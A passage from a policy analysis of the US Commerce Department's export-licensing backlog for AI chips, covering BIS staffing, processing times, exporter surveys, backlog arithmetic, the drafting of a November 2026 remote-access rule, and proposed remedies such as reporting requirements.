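|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Average processing time | – | 38 days | 62 days |
| Share approved | – | 85% | Not in the report |
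| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |

BIS approved 85% of license applications in 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The other 15% include applications that BIS returned without a decision as well as those it refused.

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign threats to communications technology, and almost all the rest to enforcement. The licensing side gained one position, going from 217 to 218. GAO found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan, having last made one in 2016.

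The number of licensing staff since then is unclear. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Warren cited a loss of roughly 20% of staff across the whole Commerce Department and asked BIS how many of its own employees had left (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Average processing time rose from 38 days to 62, but BIS reports that it was already 60 days in 2024. Nearly all of the recorded increase therefore came before President Trump returned to office, though Warren and others blame the current leadership for it.

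The average also leaves out applications that officials haven't decided. Suppose BIS decides 80 of 100 applications in 40 days each and sets the other 20 aside. The published average would be 40 days whether those 20 have waited two months or two years.

Surveys of exporters suggest much worse delays. CSIS questioned 31 companies, mostly large chip firms, in early 2026, and 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes a July survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Two thirds of the companies had waited at least three months for a pending licence, and 31% had licences pending for one to two years.

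Both surveys had small samples, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The surveys and the official average may all be accurate, because chip companies send BIS some of its hardest cases and many of its other cases are routine.

### Why applications waited

BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 while it waited for political appointees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). It paused and resumed processing several times over the following months. By August a former official, now a lawyer, was telling clients that licensing had "almost become stagnant" because of staff cuts (Export Compliance Daily). A 43-day government shutdown followed in the autumn.

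Staff shortages don't explain all of the delays. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to reach the final approval stage and then wait for guidance from BIS's leaders. Warren cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was holding up applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents himself. Other sources say he hurried the H200 approvals. Both accounts could be true if he was personally deciding which applications moved forward.

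Caution about China plausibly explains some of the delays, because a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse. But it is a poor explanation for delays on sales to allies. Licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to chip industry data in Transport Topics.

AI chips add few cases. BIS expected the H200 policy to bring in about a hundred applications a year, or 0.3% of its 2025 total. But each one may involve thousands of chips, a complicated group of companies and several intelligence reports, so it takes far more of an expert's time than a routine case. Some of the companies CSIS surveyed said BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors.

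### How a backlog grows

Delays can build up quickly. Suppose officials can decide 100 applications a week and 130 arrive. Over a 13-week quarter, the backlog grows by 390 applications, so a company that applies at the end of the quarter waits almost four weeks before anyone opens its file.

When arrivals fall back to 100 a week, the backlog stays the same size, because officials still decide only 100 a week. If they raise that to 110, clearing the backlog takes another 39 weeks, so a three-month rush causes delays for a year.

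The government could instead exempt the simplest cases, but the remaining cases would be harder. If it exempts 40 of the 130 weekly applications, the backlog falls by 10 a week only if the other 90 take no longer on average than applications do now. If they take 20% longer, officials can decide only about 83 a week, and the backlog keeps growing, though more slowly.

The November 2026 rule could cause a rush of this kind. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027. At the 2025 average processing time of 62 days, an operator would have to apply by 17 December to get an answer in time. Many operators will not have found out who owns their customers by then. Applications to export new chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three newly covered countries will reach the same staff at the same time.

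### What each kind of gate demands

| Type of gate | Main work before shipment | Main work afterwards | Likely result if staff are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exception | Writing clear conditions | Auditing exporters' certificates and reports | Misuse that nobody notices |
| Vetted buyers | One thorough review of each buyer | Site visits and inventories | Approvals based on old information |
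| Case-by-case review | Analysis of every buyer and use | Checking conditions | Long delays or careless approvals |
| Presumption of denial | Little, unless many applicants seek exceptions | Investigating smuggling | Honest buyers refused, smugglers missed |
| Deadline for existing operators | A surge of applications | Finding operators that never applied | Missed deadlines, with little effect on operators that ignore the rule |

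BIS is better equipped to check shipments afterwards than to investigate buyers beforehand. Of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before the goods were shipped, or about one for every 565 applications it processed. These numbers cover all kinds of goods, and most applications don't justify a visit, but an application to ship several thousand chips to a new company in Malaysia does.

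Officers posted at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, which covered 73 countries. They can count servers in a data centre, but enforcing the control on remote use requires people who can read customer contracts and network records.

BIS says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff in 2026. The new staff would help most with exceptions and vetted buyers, where the work comes after shipment. The January and November 2026 rules both rely on case-by-case review, which needs more licensing analysts. If BIS doesn't hire them, its reviews may be weak enough that a simple rule would do better, as in the earlier screening model.

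### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

The November 2026 rule was unusual because, according to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The division of work may have been less clear than that. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said shortly before the rule's publication that the Commerce Department was finalising it.

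The press release doesn't explain why other departments took over. One possible reason is that the White House had lost confidence in the Commerce Department. A Washington Examiner editorial, listed as RealClearPolitics' *Congress Must Hold Lutnick To the New China Chip Rule* (2026), says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted the controls. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson's *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (2026), published two days before the rule's release, reported that the department was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns among cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that former officials also accuse the department of failing to act on evidence of smuggling.

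The arrangement has a reasonable defence. The National Security Council exists to settle differences between departments. The Treasury runs US financial sanctions, which also require officials to trace ownership and to control services that companies provide abroad. A president who wants a rule quickly can also choose who drafts it.

The problem lies in applying the rule, because the Treasury officials who wrote it won't normally help to interpret it. The Treasury has no regular vote on licences under the 1995 order. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. If the White House wanted to get around a reluctant department, it did so only in drafting the rule, not in applying it.

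The Treasury does not always favour tighter controls either. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The drafters also got less outside technical advice than they could have. Zheng reports that BIS has cut most meetings of its technical advisory committees, through which companies used to comment on planned rules. The government then put this rule into force before inviting public comments. A meeting with data-centre operators might have exposed the ambiguity in how several Chinese customers count towards the 12 million TPP limit.

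### Decisions that nobody can see

Because licence records are confidential, a company can't learn much from other companies' applications. It may not even know the status of its own. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, and the work gives well-connected lawyers a reason to favour the current system.

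BIS also makes policy through private letters to individual companies, as it did when it restricted the H20. In Zheng's survey, 38% of respondents named the growing use of such letters and similar tools as a problem. The letters let officials act before a buyer can stockpile, but a competitor that doesn't receive one has to guess whether it will face the same restriction.

Bargaining over individual cases makes the outcome even harder to guess. A company that saw Nvidia offer a share of its revenue might reasonably wonder whether a good application was enough. Terms for a whole country can also change abruptly. According to Warren's letter, BIS changed the status of the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which gave G42 access to advanced chips without a licence.

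Unanswered applications also make BIS's record hard to judge, because the official figures don't count them as denials. BIS presents its strictness as an improvement, saying that it granted only 16 new licences involving companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, while the Biden administration granted more than 2,100. Those numbers suggest a tougher policy towards listed companies, but they don't show how BIS treated unlisted buyers, such as those allowed to buy H200s, or how many applications it left undecided.

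### Which remedies would help?

More money would help with ordinary delays. Fifty more licensing analysts, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $10 million a year, about 5% of BIS's 2024 budget. They would need time to learn the work and would make little difference to applications waiting for Kessler. CSIS recommends letting career staff decide more routine and low-risk cases, which would cost almost nothing and free senior officials to work on large chip orders.

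The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026, which Democrat Gregory Meeks and Republican Darrell Issa introduced in the U.S. Congress in April, would put more pressure on BIS to meet the 90-day limit. According to Congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, BIS would also have to tell applicants the reasons for a delay after 120 days. That requirement suggests the sponsors expected BIS to keep missing the 90-day limit.

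A stricter deadline would need a consequence for missing it. If overdue applications were approved automatically, a front company would benefit from submitting a complicated one. Automatic refusal would punish honest buyers for the office's delays. Sending overdue cases automatically to the next committee would be safer. Officials could still avoid the deadline by returning difficult applications without a decision, so Congress would need to watch how often they did that.

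Published criteria would help applicants and save officials' time. BIS could state, for example, that a buyer of more than 1,000 chips must name its largest customers and prove that it has a power connection. Evaders would read the criteria too, but that matters less for a requirement to prove a power connection than for a performance threshold.

Vetting trusted buyers would remove many repeat applications. But unless BIS shares its files with the other departments, a mistake in one review could affect years of shipments.

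Reports to Congress are the easiest remedy, but they have to cover the right cases. A law that Trump signed in August 2025 requires BIS to report certain applications each year, including the companies' names, the item, its value and the decision. Export Compliance Daily explains that this covers only buyers that are both in arms-embargoed countries and on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List. The Pentagon's list doesn't count, so a report could leave out a very large sale to a company such as Tencent. Exporters also worry that the names will leak.

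The Meeks and Issa bill would avoid most of that risk by requiring quarterly totals instead of names. According to CongressDocket, another legislative site, BIS would have to report how many applications it had approved, denied, returned and put on hold, with average and median review times for each country and type of product. Congress could then see whether BIS was quickly approving chips for one country while leaving applications for another unanswered. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the age of the oldest pending cases, which averages of completed reviews leave out.
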